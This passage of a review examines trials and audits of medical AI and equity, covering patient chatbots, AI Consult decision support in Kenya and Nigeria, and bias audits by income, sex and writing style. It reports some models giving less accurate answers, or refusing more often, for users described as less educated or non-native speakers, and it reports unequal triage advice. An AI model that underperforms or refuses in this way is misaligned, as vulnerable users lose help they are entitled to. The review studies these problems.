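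This is one of the few trials with a planned comparison of effects by income and education. Consultations were shorter with PreA at every level of both. The exception was doctors' attentiveness, which patients who used PreA rated higher overall, but not significantly so among those with incomes above 5,000 yuan a month. The chatbot may have improved the experience of poorer patients more, but each group had only about 150 high-income patients, so a real gain among them could easily have gone undetected.

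Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doubts that shorter consultations are better when they were already so short. Patients spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot to save 1.3 minutes with the doctor, so part of the gain comes from shifting work onto them. Basu also warns that health systems could give poor patients mainly an algorithm while richer ones keep their time with a doctor. Tao and colleagues did not test whether diagnoses were more accurate or patients healthier.

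The time saved could still improve access if doctors used it to see more people. Doctors in the trial saw 28.5 patients a shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside it. However, this comparison was not randomized, and patients waited equally long in both groups.

A Google trial, reported in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), compared an ordinary chatbot with one that leads people step by step through preparing for a doctor's visit. Among users who answered a survey, 73.8% of those who had the step-by-step version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who had the ordinary one. Both versions ran on the same model, so the improvement came from the structure of the conversation.

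But the researchers could analyse only 802 of the 5,960 people they randomised, because most never started a conversation. Those who remained may differ between the two groups. For example, 35% of conversations with the step-by-step chatbot were about specialist appointments, compared with 23% of those with the ordinary one. Only 59 people reported on a visit that had taken place, too few to tell whether the preparation helped. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, who all used Google's health app on Android phones, were probably more health literate than most patients.

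### Teaching people to use a chatbot

The PreA team also ran a community trial to test whether a little training helps people get more from a chatbot. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, 59% of them in the countryside. Everyone consulted the same chatbot, but a randomly chosen half first had access to videos of 30 seconds or less on how to start, steer and end a conversation.

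Raters read the conversations without knowing who had received the training, and scored how well each person understood their own health needs. People with the training scored 2.95 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.34 for the others. The training helped people aged 40 or over twice as much as younger people (0.76 points against 0.38), but helped rural people less than urban people (0.53 against 0.73). Brief training could therefore narrow the gap between older and younger people, which was the largest gap in Sichuan, while widening the gap between rural and urban people.

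The score measures how people talked with the chatbot, which is what the videos taught, so it is weak evidence about their health afterwards. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, because doctors were scarce and reluctant to record their usual consultations.

In the pilot study, only 4 of 10 people in mountainous areas could complete a consultation, because the network was too weak. A developer who tested only in cities would not have found this problem. After engineers adapted the chatbot to poor connections, about 1.7% of rural participants and 1.0% of urban ones dropped out of the main trial because of network problems, a difference that could be due to chance.

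### Chatbots for depression and anxiety

Chatbots come closest to replacing care in mental health, where uninsured Americans use AI much more than insured ones. Mental health trials often compare a chatbot with no treatment, which is a realistic comparison for someone who cannot get a therapist.

Researchers had tested scripted chatbots for years before generative AI. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found that the chatbots consistently reduced symptoms of depression in the short term, but results for anxiety were mixed. The earliest of these trials gave college students a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks. Students are easy to recruit but better educated than most people who go without treatment.

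The best-known trial of a generative chatbot tested Therabot, which Heinz and colleagues built at Dartmouth College and reported on in 2025. *The Digital Mirror*, a review of generative AI in mental health, describes it as a month of treatment for 210 people with conditions including depression and anxiety. Their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. However, staff monitored the conversations and could step in, and people using an ordinary chatbot at home cannot count on that.

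*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a specialised therapy app, ChatMind, with the free version of ChatGPT and with no intervention. The three-week trial included 147 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. Compared with people who got no intervention, both groups of chatbot users improved moderately on a standard depression questionnaire, by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Scores on a second depression scale and on measures of anxiety and well-being did not change significantly.

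If a free general chatbot works as well as a specialised app, people who cannot pay for the app lose little by using the chatbot. But only 44 people used ChatMind and 60 used ChatGPT, so the trial could have missed a considerable difference between the two.

Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, even though the researchers emailed reminders twice a week. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the app recorded its own sessions while ChatGPT users only had to confirm theirs. Without reminders, people would probably complete fewer sessions. People who work irregular hours or share a phone may find it especially hard to keep up, so dropout could reduce the benefit most among poorer users.

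Recruitment can also exclude the people who get the least care. Kuta and colleagues recruited participants through Instagram, emails and a well-being app owned by the company behind ChatMind. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, an American trial that compared a generative version of Woebot with the scripted one, required participants to own a smartphone.

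### How few trials report results by income or education

| Trial | Number analysed | What it reports about social groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 11,666 visits | Take-up by age, sex and occupation |
| Tao and colleagues | 2,069 people | Effects by income, education and work status |
| Li and colleagues | 2,113 people | Effects by age and by town or countryside |
| Tan and colleagues | 802 people | Links between age or sex and people's ratings |
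| Kuta and colleagues | 147 people | Effects adjusted for education |

Of the four larger trials, only the PreA trial reports effects by both income and education, and it measured consultations and patients' impressions, not health. Basu cites a review that found limited reporting of participants' characteristics in trials of medical AI. Tan and colleagues recommend that future trials record education, socioeconomic status and insurance, which theirs did not take into account.

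Kuta and colleagues adjusted for education, which prevents a chance imbalance between the trial groups from distorting the average effect. The result is still a single average rather than separate results by education level, so it could hide a large benefit for graduates and none for anyone else.

Small trials have a good reason not to compare social groups, because detecting a difference between the effects on two equal halves of the participants takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. But the Sichuan trial, with 11,666 visits, 44% of them by farmers, is large enough to detect a gap of about 2.5 points between the effect on farmers' prescriptions and the effect on everyone else's, which is roughly half the overall effect. The hospital's existing records would be enough to look for that gap.

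## Field trials of AI support for health workers where doctors are scarce

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in OECD countries. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, cite this gap to explain why mid-level health workers provide much of the primary care in Kenya and many other countries. The Nigerian experiment that posted doctors to health centres suggests that a lack of skill, as well as staff, is part of the problem.

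With decision support, patients would not need a phone or need to describe their symptoms to a chatbot, and a clinic that installed the software could use it for everyone it treats. In Sichuan, by contrast, five in six patients never used the chatbot the hospital offered. But decision support helps patients only if the health worker follows good advice and has the means to act on it.

### How AI Consult works

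The largest field studies took place at Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most of the patients. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes the patients as coming from every social class, with many from informal settlements.

Penda introduced the first version of its decision support tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. Officers had to click a button to send their notes to an OpenAI model and get comments back. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers had used the tool. The advice fitted local guidelines in 99% of them, but in 115 visits (7.8%) it included something potentially harmful, most often an unsuitable medicine.

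Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, yet 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations ended up at least partly in the final record. The reviewers found a safety concern in 547 of the officers' original notes, but the advice reduced or removed a risk in only 118 visits. Officers were more likely to adopt a harmful suggestion than to correct their own risky plan. The researchers found no patient who came to harm as a result. Some of the model's mistakes involved local usage and conditions. It read "FGC", an officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", and it flagged an oxygen reading that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

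The second version, from January 2025, needs no click. The clinic's software sends the record to GPT-4o whenever an officer finishes typing in one of five parts of it: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. The model also receives a summary of clinical guidelines and some example cases. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds:

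- **Green** means no concern, and appears as a tick.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a possible danger to the patient. The officer must acknowledge the message before continuing, but can still leave the plan as it is.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. GPT-4o could not listen to the boy's heart, but it issued a yellow alert advising Njeri to check it because the clinic had recorded a high heart rate. Njeri heard an abnormal sound and referred the boy to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

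### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its officers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without it. Independent doctors, who did not know the study was about AI, read the notes from 5,666 of these visits and looked for errors.

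After a month to get used to the tool, officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history than officers without it. The reported figures imply that the doctors found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 34% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% of visits with it and 57% without it.

The improvement depended on Penda's managers as well as on the software. AI Consult ran in the comparison group without showing officers its alerts, so the researchers could count the red alerts those officers would have seen. At first, officers in both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached officers individually and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved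 red alert fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

For officers with the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they were learning from it. They may also have been learning to write notes that GPT-4o rates well.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes for officers with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes for the others. In a clinic with a permanent queue, an officer who took that much longer per visit would see about a fifth fewer people, which would reduce access. In the later randomised trial, however, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

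OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it. A more basic limitation is that the doctors judged care from officers' notes. AI Consult encourages officers to write longer notes, which can make the same care look better. When LLMs rated the notes instead, treatment errors appeared to fall by 19% to 22%, and Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because an LLM had also guided the writing.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officer had AI Consult did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose officer did not have it. This difference could be due to chance, and only about four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reports can also be misleading, because those who received unsuitable medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only suitable medicines (7.9% against 12.3%).

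### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues tested the effect on patients more rigorously between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Researchers who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Six Kenyan family doctors then judged which patients had experienced "treatment failure", defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

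Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 patients (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Chance could explain either difference.

The two can point in opposite directions because the groups were spread differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, for instance because their patients are sicker, a group with a larger share of its patients there will look worse overall. The table shows a hypothetical case with two clinics in which AI reduces treatment failures by a fifth.

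| Clinic | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A, where failure is rare | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| B, where failure is common | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

Patients do better with AI at each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of the AI group attended clinic B. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

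Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their results, but the uneven numbers make this a likely cause. Their estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics, which makes this agreement weaker support. The adjusted ratio still deserves more weight than the raw rates, but it is weak evidence of a benefit because its direction depends on the adjustment.

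The low failure rate also made a benefit hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. In a group of about 4,700 patients, a 2% rate means 94 failures, and a 23% fall would prevent about 22 of them. The difference between two groups of this size typically varies by chance by about 13 failures, or about 16 if each officer's patients tend to have similar results. A difference usually has to be twice that, or about 26 to 32 failures, to be statistically significant.

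By the same method, a trial would need at least 40,000 patients to detect a 23% fall reliably. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. He may have been referring to rarer events such as hospital stays and deaths, for which Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000. The trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which rules out a large effect in either direction.

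Failures were rare partly because many patients had infections that usually clear up whatever the officer does, and the trial left out people who needed emergency treatment. Two weeks is also too short for better control of blood pressure or diabetes to prevent a stroke. The trial could therefore show no drop in failures whether the tool was useful or only improved the paperwork.

### Better notes without better treatment

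The headline of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* is based on the quality of the visit notes. Family doctors reviewed 2,000 of the trial's visits. The odds that they considered the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult as without it, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

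Agweyu and colleagues found no such improvement when they looked at specific illnesses. Officers chose the right antibiotic treatment, or correctly gave none, in 42% of fever cases with AI Consult and 46% without it. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they saw with the tool and 5.5% without it. The fever comparison covered only 315 patients, so it could have missed a real difference. The blood pressure comparison covered more than 5,500, so a substantial increase in diagnoses is unlikely.

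Officers in both groups classed about half of the adults they assessed as at risk of diabetes, but tested only 5% to 6% of those. The trial report does not give the reason. If patients were unwilling to pay for the test, better advice to officers would change little.

A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel considered 72% of their decisions unjustified. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, unlike in the earlier rollout, so the result is closer to what a clinic could expect without special effort.

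The trial may have underestimated the effect of AI Consult. It began in the same network four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool. Penda also audits its officers' work regularly, which leaves less to improve than at an ordinary clinic.

Using the model cost about $0.04 per patient, excluding software development, training and support, and spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 per patient lower with AI Consult. Even with the excluded costs, the tool is cheap enough that a small benefit to patients could justify it.

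### Doctors who saw the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether notes are a good guide to care, in a trial at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025. Each of 660 patients first saw a community health extension worker. These workers have a three-year diploma and are often the main providers in rural public clinics. The worker examined the patient, wrote a care plan, got comments on it from an LLM, and could then revise it.

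The patient next saw a doctor, who made an independent assessment and provided the treatment, so the AI's advice did not affect anyone's care. The doctor later compared the health worker's original and revised plans and was not supposed to know which was which, but because of a software error, the comparison was fully blind only for the later patients. Its results cover about 450 people. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms.

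In response to the AI's advice, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%. They said the advice had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients.

The doctors saw little improvement, finding something wrong with 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans missing a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, and the share missing needed care instructions fell by 2.2 points, from 41%. But the number of tests that the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

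The laboratory results were also mixed. Health workers had planned malaria tests for 54% of patients, although only 2.6% had malaria, since it was the dry season. With the advice, they planned malaria tests for 50%, but added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and only one of each was positive. Since 11% of the patients assessed for anaemia had it, the advice was no better than chance at identifying whom to test for it. The plans would have treated these three conditions wrongly about 7% of the time, with or without the advice.

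Three academic doctors, who never met the patients, reviewed the records of 59 of them. The researchers chose these patients because the treating doctor thought the original plan especially harmful or saw a large difference between the two plans. The table compares the academic doctors' judgements on these patients with the treating doctor's.

| Problem with the plan | Academic reviewers: original plan | Change after advice | Treating doctors: original plan | Change after advice |
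|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63% | −16 points | 93% | −4 points |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50% | −13 points | 90% | −5 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% | −8 points | 47% | −7 points |

All the changes the reviewers found were statistically significant, but none of those the treating doctors found were. With so few patients, the treating doctors' figures cannot rule out improvements nearly as large as the reviewers found. But the two groups also disagreed about which plan was better. The reviewers thought the revised plan was less harmful for about 38% of patients and the original for 13%, whereas the treating doctors slightly preferred the originals (41% against 34%).

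Abaluck and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM's comments led health workers to change their plans for these patients, and the reviewers valued the changes more than the treating doctors did. The reviewers had more training and may have better understood the long-term danger. Or the treating doctors may have learned from talking to the patients that they had come about something else and were unlikely to keep taking the tablets. In that case the changes would help less than the reviewers thought, especially for people who could not afford years of treatment.

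The treating doctors were not always right either. They did not order a test for about nine in ten of the patients who turned out to be anaemic. Disagreeing with them therefore does not prove an error, and the study may underestimate the benefit of the advice.

### Why the advice helped so little

One possible reason is that the LLM received only what the health worker had written down. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by replacing the health worker's description of each patient with the doctor's and generating the advice again. The suggestions about laboratory tests moved closer to the doctor's decisions, but those about medicines hardly changed. Missing information explains only part of the problem, unless the doctors' own notes also left out important findings.

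The timing of the advice may matter more than this test suggests. The Nigerian health workers got comments on a finished plan, whereas AI Consult responds during the visit, when the officer can still ask another question or listen to the patient's heart. History-taking errors also fell more than any other kind in the 2025 Kenyan study.

Health workers also had difficulty telling good advice from bad. In Nigeria, the LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither clearly. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer to the doctor's, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen at random. Their judgement was therefore a weak safeguard against bad advice. In Kenya, officers often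 failed to act on good advice.

Doctors can have the same difficulty. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 American doctors worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* reports that in a larger trial, access to GPT-4o improved the performance of 249 doctors in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands on written cases. If doctors benefit too, AI could improve care in poor countries without narrowing the gap with rich ones.

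A lack of medical knowledge in the models is a less convincing explanation. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda. Local GPs, senior nurses and five LLMs answered them, and experts rated a sample of the answers on 11 criteria. All five LLMs scored higher than the clinicians. GPT-4o and Gemini 2 averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and Gemini 2 beat the GPs by an average of 0.83 points. An answer from a GP cost $5.43 and one from an LLM less than half a cent, though the GPs' fees were probably higher than they would be in routine work.

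The Rwandan study left out much of what makes advice difficult in a clinic. The researchers trained the health workers to describe each case fully, and nurses then rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions they submitted, some because information was missing. Nobody had to act on the answers. The raters also seemed to prefer the LLMs' long, structured replies to the clinicians' short ones. Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, had a similarly encouraging result in Nigeria, where raters preferred 36 health workers' answers when the workers had help from ChatGPT. Those raters also judged written answers, not treatment.

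GPT-4o did well on the Rwandan questions but had no clear effect on patients in Kenya, so a stronger model would not necessarily help patients. Models have improved greatly since these studies and would probably make fewer unhelpful suggestions, which would matter most where health workers cannot tell which suggestions to ignore. But a better model cannot make officers act on red alerts, as coaching did in Kenya.

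Shortages of medicines and tests cannot explain much of the disappointing result in either country. Penda's clinics have their own laboratories and pharmacies, and the community clinic in Kano used those of the larger clinic. Shortages would be a much greater obstacle in a rural public clinic, where a correctly prescribed medicine may be out of stock.

### Beyond well-run city clinics

Last Mile Health's *AI in service of community health* (2026) describes community health workers across Africa who travel long distances and have little or no electricity or internet. Poor rural patients often have no other contact with the health system. AI Consult needs a computer, an electronic record and a connection fast enough to return advice during the visit, so the clinics with the fewest skilled staff may be the last to get it. Those clinics also have the most room for improvement, which the trials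 in Nairobi and Kano could not measure.

Two newer projects aim to reach these workers. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* describes a phone service that lets health workers consult generative AI by voice, without a smartphone or the internet. In Rwanda, a study that began in July 2025 is examining whether an LLM could help community health workers decide which patients to refer. According to PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*, these workers currently refer some patients too late and others unnecessarily. An unnecessary referral can mean a day's travel and a fee for a poor family, so better decisions could improve access even if treatment stayed the same.

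Funders are investing before these results are available. The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty charity, reports that in January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a joint $50 million investment in AI tools for 1,000 clinics. That many clinics could enroll the 40,000 or more patients that a conclusive trial would need. If the funders chose at random which clinics got the tools first and recorded patients' incomes, they could measure whether the tools improve treatment and whether poorer patients benefit as much as others.

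## Whether AI answers differ with the patient's income, education or language

Few trials record patients' incomes, but researchers can use an audit, which is cheaper than a trial, to check whether a model treats rich and poor patients alike. They give the model a medical case, change one detail that should not affect the answer, such as the patient's income or the spelling of the message, and compare the replies. Any difference must come from the changed detail or from chance.

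### One message from two patients

For *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) wrote a message from someone with blurred vision, morning nausea, spots before the eyes and a two-week headache that painkillers do not relieve. The sender was a 25-year-old man in one version and a 25-year-old woman in the other. Wong sent each version 30 times to three models and counted the replies that recommended going to an emergency department.

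| Model | Man, 25 | Woman, 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.3% | 0% |

The repeats are necessary because a model can answer the same message differently each time. At these rates, GPT-5.4-mini would give the man different advice about 44% of the time if he sent the same message twice (2 × 0.667 × 0.333). If an audit sent each version only once, this variation could look like bias.

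The symptoms suggest raised pressure inside the skull. In young women, a likely cause is idiopathic intracranial hypertension, in which the pressure rises without a tumour or other visible cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named this condition in every reply to the man and the woman, but 96.7% of its replies to the man also raised a possible tumour or other growth. All three models gave men and women the same advice at age 65, when the condition is much rarer.

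The models were therefore probably responding to a real difference in risk. Wong argues that they still made a mistake, because the condition can lead to permanent loss of sight and both causes need urgent investigation. But no doctors judged which advice was right, and many of the replies that recommended an appointment instead of the emergency department recommended an urgent one.

### Income, insurance and occupation

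In the best-known audit by income, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended advanced tests such as CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients.

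TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare* reports that both commercial and open models showed bias when tested on 32 versions of patient cases, 31 with a social label and one without. Half of the cases were real and half invented. Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* reports that the models recommended a mental health assessment for 80% of patients described as Black and homeless and 77% of those described as White and homeless.

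With so many answers, even a difference of a fraction of a percentage point can be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that a bias would affect many patients. Richer patients also don't always benefit from extra scans, since an unnecessary scan brings a bill and perhaps a false alarm, but poorer patients may go without a diagnosis if they miss a scan they need.

*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 100 invented cases of digestive illness. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.49 times as high when the patient was labelled low-income as when the patient had no label. If the models recommended an assessment for 20% of patients without a label, they would recommend one for about 27% of low-income patients. Depression is more common among people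 with low incomes, so some of the extra recommendations may be appropriate. But a doctor who follows them may treat a poor patient's stomach pain as psychological.

The pattern was different in three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave the models 19 cases, varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, and collected 45,600 answers. The models recommended referral to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often for uninsured patients than for insured ones, and 0.8 points more often for patients with low incomes than for those with high incomes. Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as possible refusals to treat people who might not be able to pay. Most of the insurance gap came from Qwen. Recommendations for scans did not differ significantly.

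Education made less difference than sex, ethnicity or income. Changing the patient's education significantly altered where the models ranked the correct diagnosis in only 3 of the 19 cases. In a case of panic attack, the models included the correct diagnosis among their top three 53.3% of the time when the patient had only primary schooling, compared with 31.8% when the patient had been to university.

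Some models even favour poorer patients when judging urgency. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) took 352 records of children's emergency visits and added one phrase at a time about the family or the circumstances of the visit. Ten open models, which hospitals can run on their own computers, rated the urgency on a five-level scale, with instructions to ignore income, insurance, language and similar details. The table shows how often each phrase changed the rating given by one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B.

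| Phrase added to the record | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Private insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Clear understanding of the condition | 18.5% | 1.1% |
| Limited understanding | 4.6% | 7.7% |

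Even the phrase about speaking English changed 19% of Qwen2.5-7B's urgency ratings, so almost any added text can affect them. Comparing the two phrases in each pair is more useful. The model mostly lowered the urgency for children from high-income neighbourhoods and raised it for children from low-income areas, who would therefore see a doctor sooner.

Adding phrases about income, insurance, neighbourhood or housing changed 17% of the urgency ratings by Qwen2.5-7B and 57% of those by GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. After Aljohani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B further on triage cases, the share of its ratings that changed fell to 5%. The retrained model still raised the urgency in every case when they added that the patient, a child, was having a seizure, so it had not learned to ignore all added text. But nurses had assigned most of the urgency levels in its training data, so the model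 could be consistent and still repeat the nurses' mistakes.

*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) tested how GPT-5's chat model chose which of two patients should get a scarce service, such as a faster specialist appointment. The model made 30,618 such choices and was told that both patients had the same need and would benefit equally. When one patient had a high-status job, such as surgeon or chief executive, and the other was an otherwise similar hourly service worker, the model chose the high-status patient only about 30% of the time. It was also less likely to choose hospital donors and friends of the hospital's leaders.

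Forcing a model to choose between two equally matched patients exaggerates bias, because even a slight preference decides the result. GPT-5 also chose the patient listed first 76.6% of the time, though order is not a valid reason to prefer a patient. Outside such tests, chatbots seldom have to choose between two patients.

These audits found no consistent bias against poorer patients. A high-income label led to more scans in one audit, but wealth or status lowered a patient's priority in two others. Gandhi and Balas suggest that models could learn to favor people of higher status from their training text, while later training against discrimination could push them the other way. The balance may differ between models and tasks, so an audit of scans is a poor guide to bias in triage.

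### Race and sex in newer models

Researchers have audited models for racial and sex bias for longer than for income bias, so those audits are better evidence of whether newer models have improved. GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment depending on the patient's race and sex. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) repeated the test with 17 newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, some in several settings. Their prompts either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them through a name.

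Across 58,080 answers, no difference between patient groups remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer about as often as repeating the same question. In 237 of 238 comparisons on cases written by a clinician, the models' pain ratings for different groups were equivalent to within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise, and in a smaller set of cases Young and Matthews could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

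Recommendations varied far more between models than with the patient's identity. For the same cases with a White male patient, one model recommended the higher opioid dose 6% of the time and another 93% of the time.

Bias may now depend more on stigmatised circumstances than on race. Young and Matthews cite an audit of emergency triage that compared the priority AI models gave patients with what happened to those patients. Mentioning homelessness, a psychiatric history or drug use led to harmful changes in priority, while mentioning race, language or insurance did not. Poverty makes homelessness much more likely, so a model that treats patients the same whatever their stated income could still disadvantage some of the poorest.

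The results for gender are less reassuring. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Young and Matthews' other audit, found that swapping the patient's gender changed the triage rating in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on which of five commercial models they used. Other research they cite found that clinical models changed their decision in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases when asked the same question again. The lowest rates in *EQUITRIAGE* could therefore be mostly random variation, but the highest probably are not. Wong's results also came from recent models, so newer models can still treat men and women very differently, at least for some symptoms.

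An answer can also be accurate but too hard to read. In *Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025), the small 2024 model Llama-3-8B wrote 42,000 replies to patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. By a standard formula's estimate, a reader would need about 22.5 years of schooling to understand the replies to men, 22.7 for those to women and 24.6 for those to intersex patients. Replies to Indigenous patients were also harder to read than those to most other groups.

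All these reading levels are higher than a university degree requires. The formula may exaggerate the difficulty, because it can treat a list without full stops as one long sentence. But if the replies were anywhere near this hard to read, people with little schooling would have struggled with all of them, and the two-year gap between groups would matter less. Kondrup and Imouza did not vary income or education, and did not check whether the advice was correct.

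### Spelling, style and education

People seldom tell a chatbot what they earn, but their writing can suggest how much schooling they have had. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, extra spaces, hesitant phrases or slang to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. The four models they tested advised patients to manage the problem themselves about 7% to 9% more often after these changes. Slang and dramatic language had the largest effect.

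Someone writing in a second language or on a cracked phone screen may make more typing errors, so this kind of bias could affect many people who never mention their background. It is also more dangerous than the opposite bias, because a patient who should see a doctor may stay at home.

Models can also answer differently depending on what they are told about a user's education. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before each factual question. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 answered less accurately when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of questions when the biography described a less-educated user who was not a native English speaker, compared with under 4% when there was no biography. Companies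 have since replaced all three models, and most of the questions were not medical.

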